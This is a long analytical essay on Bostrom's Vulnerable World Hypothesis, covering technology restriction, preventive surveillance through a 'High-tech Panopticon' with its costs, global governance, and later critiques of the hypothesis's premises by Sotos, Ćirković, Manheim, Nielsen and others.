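Bostrom counted ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so halting technological development would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere. He thought this unrealistic. Humanity would also survive only at its present level for ever, which he called "permanent stagnation" and counted as an existential catastrophe. Halting technology would therefore be at least as bad as most of the disasters it prevented.

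Giving up only a few dangerous lines of research would sacrifice much less. Von Neumann had argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for a ban to last, but some dangerous techniques offer little benefit. Bostrom's example was laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that might need less energy and a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bomb factories that are easier to hide. He thought the world would probably be better off if enriching uranium somehow became harder.

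Differential technological development, which he had proposed in 2002, extends this idea to the order in which inventions arrive. It can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. Suppose a new weapon brings a 1% chance of devastation each month until a defence is ready two years later. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^24, or about 21%. If researchers delay the weapon by six months and finish the defence six months sooner, the gap shrinks to a year and the risk falls to about 11%. Delaying the weapon by just one month would lower the original 21% risk by almost one percentage point.

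Bostrom also rejected the argument that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. If a scientist's work made no difference to when a discovery came, he replied, it would waste time and money, and the scientist should stop for that reason. He advised researchers and funders not to work on bioweapons or on ways for individuals to alter the climate by themselves, and to be cautious about speeding up DNA synthesis machines. They should favour technologies that mainly protect people, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

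The method fails when no defence is possible, or when attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances. In the same illustration, if the defence never comes, the risk reaches about 70% after ten years and more than 99% after fifty. Delaying the weapon by a year would only delay reaching those levels of risk by a year.

Differential development also needs people willing to do it. Bostrom addressed his advice to those who care altruistically about the long term, but many inventors work for companies that have to make money. The physicist Michael Nielsen noted in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that Bostrom had left this problem unsolved. Safety is often a *public good*, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of it. One standard remedy is to tax a technology for the harm it does to outsiders, but such a tax is harder to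 set for a disaster that may never happen than for harm that has already occurred.

Delay can also be harmful in itself. In a note to the 2019 paper, Bostrom suggested that technology probably threatens civilization more than nature does, with what he called a big proviso, that the world is not constantly losing a great deal of value. If it is, a possibility he called the *bleeding world hypothesis*, then natural processes may do more damage than inventions, and each year of delay adds to the loss.

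He gave several possible grounds for thinking that the world is bleeding. People are dying, mostly without the much longer and better lives that advanced technology might give them, and others are suffering in ways that such technology could prevent. There might also be a steady chance that a natural disaster will destroy civilization before it reaches its potential. His other grounds were more exotic, including the possibility that unknown physics would let people create vast numbers of happy universes.

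Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, developed the first of these grounds. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. At that rate, ordinary deaths reach 1.155 billion, the 2019 threshold for civilizational devastation, in less than nineteen years. If the delayed technology would have saved all those people, a delay of that length could therefore lead to as many deaths as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

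He assumed that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could raise this to 1,400. If launching the superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of no more than 33%. Bostrom also considered waiting for safer methods, and found that the best delay was usually no more than a few years unless the risk was very high and safety improved slowly.

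These calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations, and someone who gives weight to them could accept a very long delay to make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and found that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

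### Changing what people want

The second exit is to make people less inclined to do destructive things. For a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes easy, this would mean shrinking the apocalyptic residual, the group of potential attackers. Bostrom estimated that halving this group would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

He did not spell out the calculation, but his assumptions are enough to reconstruct it. Let *R* be the number of people in the residual, and let *N* be the number of successful attackers that a new technology would require to devastate civilization. Nobody knows *N* in advance. Bostrom suggested treating it as roughly *log-uniform*, which means that it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000. If the largest possible value is *M*, the chance that the residual is big enough is

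log *R* / log *M*.

Halving the residual changes this to log(*R*/2) / log *M*. The proportion by which the risk falls is therefore

log 2 / log *R*,

and *M* drops out. The fall is 10% if the residual has 1,000 members and 5% if it has a million. Halving the risk would require reducing the residual to its square root, since log √*R* is half of log *R*.

| People in the residual | Fall in risk from halving it | Size at which the risk would halve |
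|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 32 |
| 7,700 (one in a million in 2019) | 7.7% | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 1,000 |

In the middle row, halving the risk would require changing the minds of almost 99% of the world's most dangerous people. Most of the risk comes from technologies that need very few attackers, and halving a large group of potential attackers would still leave more than enough to use them.

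The estimate depends on the log-uniform assumption. If *N* were equally likely to be any whole number up to some maximum above *R*, halving the residual would halve the risk. But this alternative would treat a technology needing between 500,000 and a million attackers as far more likely than one needing fewer than a thousand, which seems hard to justify for an unknown invention. The formula can also overstate the benefit of shrinking the residual, because it assumes that *N* might be as large as the residual. If no technology of this kind would need more than 1,155 successful attackers, and all 7,700 people in the residual could succeed, cutting their number to 3,850 would not reduce the risk.

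Bostrom allowed one exception, for new techniques that are at first so difficult that only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use them. Screening applicants for jobs in those laboratories could then make a real difference for a few years, which might be long enough to prepare a more lasting safeguard.

Changing motives looks more promising for Type-2a vulnerabilities, because only a few governments have the power to do the damage. Bostrom noted that a "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. He thought this would be difficult to achieve, but easier than winning over almost everyone in the apocalyptic residual.

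In a Type-2b vulnerability, there are too many people to persuade. Bostrom imagines an act that saves money but devastates civilization if half the world does it. Suppose a saving of 1% of income is enough to tempt that many people, and greater altruism raises the threshold to 2%. This prevents disaster only if the act saves between 1% and 2%. Below that range, too few people would have done it anyway, and above it, enough still would. Even doubling the sacrifice people are willing to make therefore helps only in a narrow range of cases. Bostrom acknowledged that greater altruism might have a more useful indirect effect by making people more willing to support stronger government.

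### Why both kinds of government

Governments already use several narrower measures against dangerous technologies, and Bostrom found a gap in each. Censorship cannot stop someone from making the same discovery independently, and it can backfire, as when a dispute among scientists over whether to publish certain bird flu research drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. Controlling materials works for uranium but not for something as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die, even if the police are sure to catch them. One government's caution does little good if a less careful rival goes ahead.

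Preventive policing would protect against many Type-1 vulnerabilities, because the police could stop attackers whom they could not deter. It would not prevent a "safe first strike", in which the government itself is the attacker. It might even make war worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade their people effectively. But a government that could watch its own territory closely might more easily prove that it was keeping a disarmament treaty. Bostrom thought the overall effect could be good or bad.

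With effective global governance, Bostrom wrote, the solution to a "safe first strike" becomes trivial. The global authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors with whatever powers they needed to stop anyone building new ones. It might keep some weapons itself, as Russell had proposed in 1945, in case a state tried. In "worse global warming", it would make every country do its share of cutting emissions. Individual polluters would not need constant watching, because the damage builds up slowly and governments can punish them afterwards.

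Some dangers call for both preventive policing and global governance. Suppose one person could make a germ that kills billions. A country that declined to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would then endanger everybody else. Bostrom compared such a country, even if otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Preventive policing would have to work in every country, and only some form of global governance could ensure that.

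The table shows how much each exit helps with each type of vulnerability. Bostrom did not assess the exits individually for Type-0, the hidden accident, so the last row is partly an inference from his definition.

| Type of vulnerability | Restrict technology | Change motives | Police preventively | Govern globally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1: a few people can destroy a great deal | Buys time | Little help, since one attacker may be enough | Essential in the general case | Needed if some states refuse to police |
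| Type-2a: powerful actors have reason to attack | Buys time | Some help, since few governments need to change | May help or make things worse | Essential |
| Type-2b: small harms add up | Buys time | Helps only if the temptation is small | Usually unnecessary | Needed to make every state do its part |
| Type-0: a hidden risk causes an accident | Helps if people happen to avoid or delay the technology | Little help | Little help | Can enforce caution, but cannot correct a mistake that everyone makes |

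The last row is awkward for the argument because better coordination would not prevent a Type-0 accident. A world could leave the semi-anarchic default condition completely and still destroy itself this way. Bostrom claimed only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He also said that leaders with great surveillance powers might be either more or less prone to foolish decisions.

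Von Neumann's objection, that such an authority could exist only after the world had settled its quarrels, also remains. Calling the solution trivial *with* effective global governance does not explain how rival states would agree to create it. Bostrom did mention one route that needs no agreement. For the purposes of the hypothesis, it would suffice for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

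### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom illustrated preventive policing with the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies the wearer's activity from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.

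The officer can talk to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Wearers who repeatedly ignore warnings may face arrest. Wearers may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system might have.

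The Panopticon would work best against attacks that take a long time to prepare and whose preparations are visible and look different from innocent activity. Five people who spent a year developing a germ could be detected at many points. Somebody with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass might be detectable for only a few seconds, and no drone would arrive in time. The Panopticon would therefore suit "moderately easy bio-doom" much better than the easiest version of "easy nukes". Bostrom thought states could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range if they made full use of existing technology.

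Surveillance has since come closer to what Bostrom described. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) discussed an article about intelligence officers who can search enormous amounts of video by typing a description, such as two men handing over a bag or a car that keeps driving past the same spot. One European official said this let them look for "behaviour, not objects". The official's country uses the technology to monitor its cities, but this is still far less surveillance than Bostrom's scenario, in which everyone wears a camera around their neck.

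Bostrom wrote that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, this comes to about $1.08 trillion a year. The United Nations' *Gross domestic product and gross domestic product per capita* (2022) gives world GDP in 2019 as $87.7 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share would have been about 1.2%. The World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives $133 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. On that measure, the share would have been about 0.8%.

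His claim is therefore right at purchasing power parity and slightly wrong at market rates, where the cost would have to be below about $114. Market rates seem the better guide for cameras and computer chips, which cost much the same everywhere, while purchasing power parity suits the wages of local officers. The world could afford the system by either measure. But in five African economies, people consumed less than $950 each in 2019, even after adjusting for low prices. A $140 tag would take about 15% of that, so richer countries would presumably have to pay.

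Bostrom gave $140 as an example of an affordable price, not as an estimate of the system's actual cost. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, put the cost of having an AI model analyse streamed video at roughly 10 cents an hour. At that rate, watching one person around the clock would cost $876 a year, about six times Bostrom's figure. Less thorough monitoring would cost less. Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI*, estimated that AI could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million American cameras for $30 billion a year, or $300 a camera. Patel also assumed that the price would fall tenfold each year. One such drop would bring even the $876 below $140.

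Those prices cover only the AI, and the system would also need tags, a network, storage and officers. If the AI passed on one minute of each person's day, 7.7 billion people would produce about 128 million hours of recordings, enough to keep 16 million officers busy for eight hours. If the officers were paid the world's average GDP per head, they would cost about $24 for each person watched, which is affordable but takes a sixth of the budget. Bostrom thought the system might save money overall by preventing enough ordinary crime. That depends on how well it works, and he did not estimate the savings.

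A system that governments can afford might still be politically impossible. Bostrom described two ways it might come about. People might accept one convenience after another until only a small further step was needed, or governments might build it in a hurry because they feared a new weapon. He thought that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If the residual numbered 7,700 and the authorities found them all, 770,000 innocent people would be in prison. Making only the suspects wear tags would be a milder alternative.

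### Building it before the danger appears

Bostrom argued that governments might not have enough time to act if they waited for the danger to become obvious. This was his answer to anyone who accepts the rest of his argument but would prefer to wait, so that nobody has to live with the Panopticon if the danger never becomes obvious.

Bostrom drew his evidence about global governance from the Cold War. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have greatly reduced a danger that both superpowers recognised, and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He thought a worse danger might have made governments try harder, but considered this too uncertain to rely on, partly because a worse weapon might also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

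International agreements take time even when every country wants one. Governments have to explain the problem, answer objections, bargain over the details and set up institutions, and one country may change its mind while the others are still persuading the last to join. The time available may be much shorter than this takes, and protection may even have to be in place before everyone can see the danger. This could happen if people deny the risk, or if governments cannot explain it without teaching attackers how to exploit it.

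Surveillance has been growing faster than global governance, but the Panopticon would still take many years to build. To show how little warning there might be, Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had published a paper a week earlier and a blogger was now explaining how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might have only hours or days to respond.

The argument is strongest for something like this germ, because the first attack might leave no chance to respond. It is weaker for "worse global warming", where the harm builds up over decades, although much of that time could pass before the damage appeared. "Easy nukes" falls in between, because the destruction of the first cities would make the danger obvious but leave very little time to act.

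Bostrom's compromise was to build the system in advance but leave most of its powers unused. The world would then have left one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because that part depends on what states can do rather than what they do. But if there might be only hours of warning, a standby system would have to be almost complete, with tags already issued and officers trained and at their desks.

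Bostrom admitted that a surveillance system on standby could make oppression more likely. He quoted the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined a country that put compulsory cameras in people's homes and switched them on only with a warrant. The government might respect the rules for many years, but the cameras would be hard to get rid of, and a later government might use them against the people out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgment. Bostrom called this *turnkey totalitarianism*, because the means of control would already be in place. He thought technical safeguards might reduce the danger, for instance by requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the system.

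He also had two replies to those who found the remaining danger too great. The first was that a careful project begun in calm times might *reduce* the risk of totalitarianism, if the alternative was a careless one begun in a crisis. This assumes that a government in a crisis would build something worse if no system existed, and would leave an existing system's safeguards alone. The second was that some extra risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction.

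### What Bostrom concluded

Bostrom's argument supports only two powers. Governments would need to be able to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as killing everyone in a city, and to solve coordination problems between states when failure would devastate civilization. The argument does not support enforcing ordinary laws more strictly, or making states cooperate on other issues, unless doing so helps create those powers.

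He called his conclusion a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that counts in favour of something but can be outweighed. He listed other benefits of stronger policing and global governance, including less crime and fewer wars, as well as serious dangers, including a world government that nobody could ever replace. But he did not judge whether the benefits outweighed the dangers. He said little about the dangers because he thought people already understood them well, and he warned readers not to take this as a sign that the objections were weak.

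Bostrom said that the strength of the reason for the new powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Suppose that devastation is certain if the hypothesis is true and nothing changes, and that the new powers would halve this chance. They would then lower the overall risk of devastation by ten percentage points if the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, but by only one point if it has a 2% chance. The danger of abuse does not shrink in the same way, because a government can misuse a surveillance system whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the system carried a 3% risk of permanent tyranny, someone who thought tyranny and devastation equally bad should favour it in the first case and oppose it in the second.

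## 2018–2024: do the premises hold?

Bostrom did not estimate how probable the hypothesis is. He assumed that somebody would use a cheap weapon of mass destruction if it existed. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without seeing them first, and most of his examples begin with one dangerous discovery. Other writers have since examined these assumptions and rejected some.

### Would anybody use such a weapon?

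Bostrom inferred the apocalyptic residual mainly from the size and variety of the human population. In a note, he also cited hackers who attack computer systems out of greed, ideology or curiosity. Some have cut off city services to extort money. He granted that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. Greed is also a poor motive for killing everyone, because extortion requires living victims.

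In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), the philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, complained that scholars had said little about who might use these weapons. Torres compared two worlds. In World A, nearly everyone has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In World B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the people have access to it. Although World A looks more dangerous, it is the better place to live if everyone there is peaceful and some people in World B want the world to end.

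Torres followed this with two papers in 2018. According to the EA Forum essay *Who shapes global risk*, Torres tried in these papers to catalogue every kind of person or group that might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) gave historical examples of each kind. "Omnicidal" means wanting to kill everyone. The examples show that such people exist, but not how many there are or how many could succeed.

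The physician John Sotos put the number of dangerous people into a formula. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations, and suggested that they destroy themselves with biotechnology. The final version appeared in 2019. Let *E* be the number of people (or groups, or governments) with the means to end civilization, and let *P* be the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and the first attempt always succeeds, the chance that civilization survives for *y* years is

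(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

When *P* is small, this chance falls to one half after about

0.7 / (*E* × *P*) years.

Suppose a million people have the means to destroy civilization, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of using them in any year. It then has an even chance of lasting 700 years, and a 1% chance of ending within the first ten. If the number of capable people grows by 1% a year, the 700 years fall to about 210.

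Sotos based *E* on a database of medical research. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million different names appeared on scientific papers about genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. He used these figures as a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit some future technique, and said that far fewer were engineering organisms at the time. He had no data for *P* and tried different values.

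The historical record is too limited to determine *P*. If all 180,000 frequent authors had possessed the means throughout those eight years, they would have gone 1.44 million person-years without ending civilization, which would make any *P* above about two in a million unlikely. But the example above uses a *P* about two thousand times smaller. Most of these people did not have the means, so the record is even weaker evidence of what they would have done with them.

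The formula also treats *P* as known, which understates the chance of long survival. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in a trillion, and a million people have the means. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then almost 50%, because at the lower value an attack is unlikely even over that whole period. Putting the average of the two values into the formula gives less than 1%. Someone can therefore accept the formula and still doubt that devastation is "extremely likely".

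*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) included a much lower estimate based on real attacks. Earlier studies of terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found that attacks become about three times rarer for each tenfold increase in deaths. If that pattern holds for even the deadliest attacks, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. The paper assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that such a disaster would lead to extinction, which makes the yearly risk of extinction about one in 700,000. For Bostrom's lower threshold of 1.155 billion deaths, the same curve gives one attack that deadly every 34,000 years.

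This extrapolation, which the paper called "naive", assumes that future attackers will have much the same weapons as past ones. Sotos assumed that they will have far worse ones. The two estimates therefore differ mostly in their assumptions about technology, and they provide little evidence about whether people are more dangerous than they seem. The risk could be very low until someone invents a black ball, and high from then on.

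### Would the attackers be competent?

The people who want to destroy the world may not be the ones who can. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, as Bostrom thought plausible, a random group of 180,000 people has about a one-in-six chance of containing at least one. Sotos's larger group of 1.56 million would contain one or two on average.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few actors with great power. They treated a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which an attacker must complete. They assumed that actors' power follows a power law, with very many weak actors and very few strong ones, and that an actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. These assumptions described the general shape of the problem and were not based on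 measurements of real attackers.

Suppose that a million amateurs and ten governments all try, and that an amateur has a 10% chance of completing each step while a government has a 90% chance.

| Steps needed | Expected successes among a million amateurs | Expected successes among ten governments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 4.3 |

The most likely culprit is an amateur if an attack takes five steps or fewer and a government if it takes six or more, even though amateurs outnumber governments by 100,000 to one. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, too, a powerful actor would probably be responsible for any attack that occurred, but weaker actors could quickly become more likely culprits as the number of steps fell. A tool that does several steps at once could therefore turn a danger from governments into one from individuals.

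They also found that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest step matters most. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argued that one step is vastly harder than the rest. If so, only a well-funded organisation that deliberately set out to do harm could cause a global biological catastrophe, not a lone attacker or a well-meaning scientist who made a mistake. He therefore wanted intelligence agencies to look for large secret programmes, and thought it less useful to restrict the many people who work with biotechnology. His argument is theoretical too, and he offered it because he had no good data on what attackers can do.

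In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy described some everyday obstacles to making biological weapons. He said biologists have inherited a taboo against making weapons. Laboratory work is also a craft, historically learned much like an apprenticeship, so someone with a recipe may still be unable to "bake a soufflé".

The terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, thought it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want to exterminate humanity. But at present one person would find this much harder than a group would, and the group's members would have to share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups because of a relative, a lover or a wish for excitement, and few would agree to destroy the world for such reasons. This leaves groups with an unusual ideology.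 Some believe the world must end so that a better one can begin, and some want to save nature from human beings. Others might want to end all suffering by ending all life, though Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of none that had openly adopted this aim.

Kallenborn and Ackerman concluded that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe in the near to medium term. Their best example, Aum Shinrikyo, had money, members and a leader who wanted to start an apocalyptic war. The group even looked for a machine that could cause earthquakes, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people.

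This is strong evidence about the present, but the hypothesis concerns what happens if technology keeps developing. Kallenborn and Ackerman expected biotechnology to require less and less skill, and thought terrorists might be able to make a microbe that threatens humanity's existence in the not-too-distant future. They were also considering extinction or near-extinction, while Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15% of the population. The need for a group doesn't rule out his "moderately easy bio-doom" either, since that scenario requires five people. Five members of the residual would almost never meet by chance, but a sect brings like-minded people together.

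The premise that somebody would use the weapon looks sound if one person could do so alone, but much weaker if it takes a skilled team. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how far AI lowers the skill required.

### Could anyone look into the urn?

Bostrom attributed humanity's survival so far to luck. The astronomer Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replied that luck is notoriously hard to prove, and that an urn is a crude model of how people invent things. He also noted that the semi-anarchic default condition is defined by features, such as limited policing, that matter only once a dangerous technology has appeared. He would rather identify such technologies, the "black balls" in Bostrom's urn, before anyone invents them, and leave them uninvented.

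To do this, researchers would draw a map of possible technologies, similar to the technology trees in strategy games, which show players which inventions lead to which others. The researchers' map would also mark which branches lead to serious danger and which lead to protection. Ćirković pointed out that forecasters already combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations to compare technologies in particular industries, such as aerospace, but he accepted that a full map is a long way off.

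Bostrom had called a general halt to technological development "exceedingly unpromising". Ćirković answered that repairing a car looks just as unpromising to a driver who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic only needs to know what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, not every detail of every part. He thought technology should be easier to map than art or abstract science because engineers develop and test it in steps they can explain.

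Comparing a forecaster to a mechanic overstates what the forecaster knows. A mechanic has learned which parts fail by seeing many similar cars break down, but nobody has seen another technological civilization break down.

Ćirković expected critics to say that the space of possible technologies is too complicated to map. He replied that people have often declared things impossible that later became ordinary. The philosopher Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concluded that anyone who thinks the map is impossible should have to prove it. But these examples also count against him, because they show knowledgeable people failing to foresee technology. Nielsen gave another example, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry. During the Second World War, Leahy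 said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke as an expert in explosives.

A better example for Ćirković appears in one of his own notes. H. G. Wells described a nuclear war in a 1914 novel, nineteen years before Szilard thought of the chain reaction, so at least one black or grey ball was partly visible in advance. But the novel also inspired Szilard, which means Wells helped bring the danger closer. Nielsen compared this problem to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name summons it. He thought that early warnings about AI had inspired several people to found what became the leading AI companies. A public map of black balls would be the same kind of information hazard, while a secret map would be of little use to the scientists it was supposed to guide.

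Any map would also be incomplete. Nielsen argued that there are so many possible materials and devices that most technologies will never be discovered. Whether a technology is dangerous also depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less of a threat to a city with fire engines, building codes and fire-resistant materials, and a microbe that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little harm in another that is already immune. The map would therefore have to show combinations of technologies and the state of the world as well as single inventions.

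Even a rough map could help funders see where to be careful and which defences to develop early, as differential technological development requires. Bostrom had already amended his urn to allow for clues about a ball's colour, so he and Ćirković disagree less than the metaphor suggests. Chance is not part of the hypothesis, which would remain true if everyone could identify a black-ball technology in advance and someone developed it anyway. Ćirković conceded that a map can show people where it is fairly safe to go but cannot make them go there. To keep everyone away from a known danger, governments would still need some of the powers that Bostrom wanted.

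Ćirković mentioned settling other planets as another way out, though he did not expect it to happen soon. People could then test risky inventions far from most of civilization, and a disaster on one world might spare the rest.

### Does tyranny make more enemies of the world?

The other half of Ćirković's paper concerns the apocalyptic residual. He objected to treating it as a fixed list of people, since its membership changes, as does that of the richest 1%. He argued that totalitarianism creates a significant fraction of its members, and called this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

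Ye is an astrophysics graduate who watches Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Later, while she is working at a secret military base, a message arrives from an alien planet, warning humans not to reply. By then she despises humanity, so she replies and invites the aliens to invade.

If this happens in reality, universal surveillance could defeat its own purpose. Ćirković described a vicious circle in which governments increase surveillance to protect people from the residual, the surveillance gradually leads to totalitarian rule, and that rule drives more people into the residual. Governments might then respond with still more surveillance. He recommended resisting totalitarian movements and trying to win back people who have already turned to extremism. He hoped this would be easier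 with those who had turned against a tyranny, because they had started from a decent moral objection.

Although a novel can suggest how this might happen, it is not evidence of how often it does. Even in this novel, Ye's main ally is an American billionaire who turned against humanity out of concern for other species. Aum Shinrikyo, the best real example, grew in democratic Japan and turned to violence after losing an election. Supporting the claim would require comparing how often people from free and unfree countries join apocalyptic groups, and Ćirković offered no such comparison.

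Suppose the effect is real and surveillance doubles the residual. Doubling it from 7,700 people would raise the risk by about 8%, under the log-uniform assumption behind Bostrom's estimate for halving it. A surveillance system that cut the risk by 10% in other ways would still reduce it slightly overall. The circle is therefore a serious objection to a system that hardly works, but it weakens as the system stops more attacks. The objection would be stronger if the new recruits were unusually capable, as Ye was.

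### Is one invention the right thing to fear?

Bostrom's definition refers to a *set* of capabilities, but his best-known examples concern a particular bomb or germ. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim proposed that the danger could instead come from complexity and interdependence. Societies could become so closely connected that an ordinary failure in one part brings down the rest, even if no single technology is a black ball.

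A simple calculation shows how this might work. Suppose each failure, such as a closed port or a broken power station, causes *r* further failures on average. As long as *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of

1 / (1 − *r*)

failures altogether. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Once *r* reaches 1, there is no longer any such limit, and a single failure can spread through the whole system. This is also how Szilard's chain reaction works.

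Companies and governments can raise *r* without noticing. A firm that closes a spare warehouse saves money but makes its customers slightly more dependent on the remaining one. If thousands of firms do this, they create something like a Type-2b vulnerability, in which many small harms add up. The danger grows faster as *r* approaches 1. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a failure to the average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90 failures.

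But connections also help places cope with failures. A country whose harvest fails can import food, and a region whose power stations break down can draw electricity from its neighbours. Whether more trade and more shared networks raise or lower *r* is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between food, electricity and finance.

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (2015) modelled how global risks trigger one another, and ran the simulation a million times. Economic, environmental and geopolitical risks had the most connections, while technological risks had fewer. The risks most likely to trigger others included severe income disparity, water shortages, corruption and the failure of global governance. This fits Manheim's picture better than it fits Bostrom's urn, though a ranking of risks does not measure how likely the whole system is to collapse. The model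 also covered only known risks, so it could not include an invention nobody has thought of.

The two kinds of danger may combine. Sotos noted that an attack need not be very deadly if a crowded world depends on a few essential services, because disrupting them could cause enough chaos by itself. Kallenborn and Ackerman imagined terrorists who use biotechnology to kill many people without threatening human survival. In their scenario, frightened governments then restrict biological research so severely that scientists are unprepared when a much worse natural pandemic arrives.

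If the danger can come from so many directions, it may make more sense to start with what needs protecting. The political scientist Nathan Sears took this approach in *Existential Security* (2020), proposing a security framework for the survival of humanity.

### A friendly world and a planet of magnesium

Nielsen gave the name "Friendly World Hypothesis" to the belief that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. Most people seem to believe this without discussing it, and Nielsen had implicitly believed it for most of his life. He thought the belief was sensible while even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the last hundred years of science should make people reconsider it.

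Nielsen deliberately did not make his hypothesis the exact opposite of Bostrom's, and he saw a range of positions between them. Someone who puts the chance of reaching such capabilities at 30% rejects both. Both hypotheses could also be true, because Nielsen wrote about extinguishing civilization, while Bostrom wrote about devastating it. For example, a world might be almost certain to lose 15% of its people at some point but extremely unlikely to lose everyone.

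"Easy nukes" requires physics that does not exist. Nielsen wanted an example that might be possible in the real universe, so he imagined a planet whose sand is made of magnesium grains and whose air is carbon dioxide. A thin coating of magnesium oxide protects each grain. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one and have no reason to think their world could burn.

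Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark. The magnesium catches fire and burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide, releasing more oxygen. The fire spreads from grain to grain and burns everything it reaches. Until then, only ignorance had protected the planet. The danger would have seemed absurd, but once people know the chemistry, almost anyone can start the fire.

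Nielsen made only a few basic checks of the chemistry and did not do the detailed calculations. He also did not discuss the objection that lightning or a meteorite might have ignited the sand long before anyone evolved to study it. His general answer to this sort of objection, like Bostrom's, was that people can make on purpose what chance almost never produces. That is convincing for a complicated molecule but much less so for a spark. The example still shows that a world could be vulnerable for a long time without its inhabitants suspecting it, but it is not evidence that the earth is such a world.

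### What evidence could decide between them?

Growing fragility should become visible gradually. Researchers could compare storms, bank failures or cyberattacks of similar size over several decades, and measure what share of the damage fell on people and businesses that were not hit directly. The world is becoming more fragile if that share is growing, but if it is shrinking, connections are doing more good than harm.

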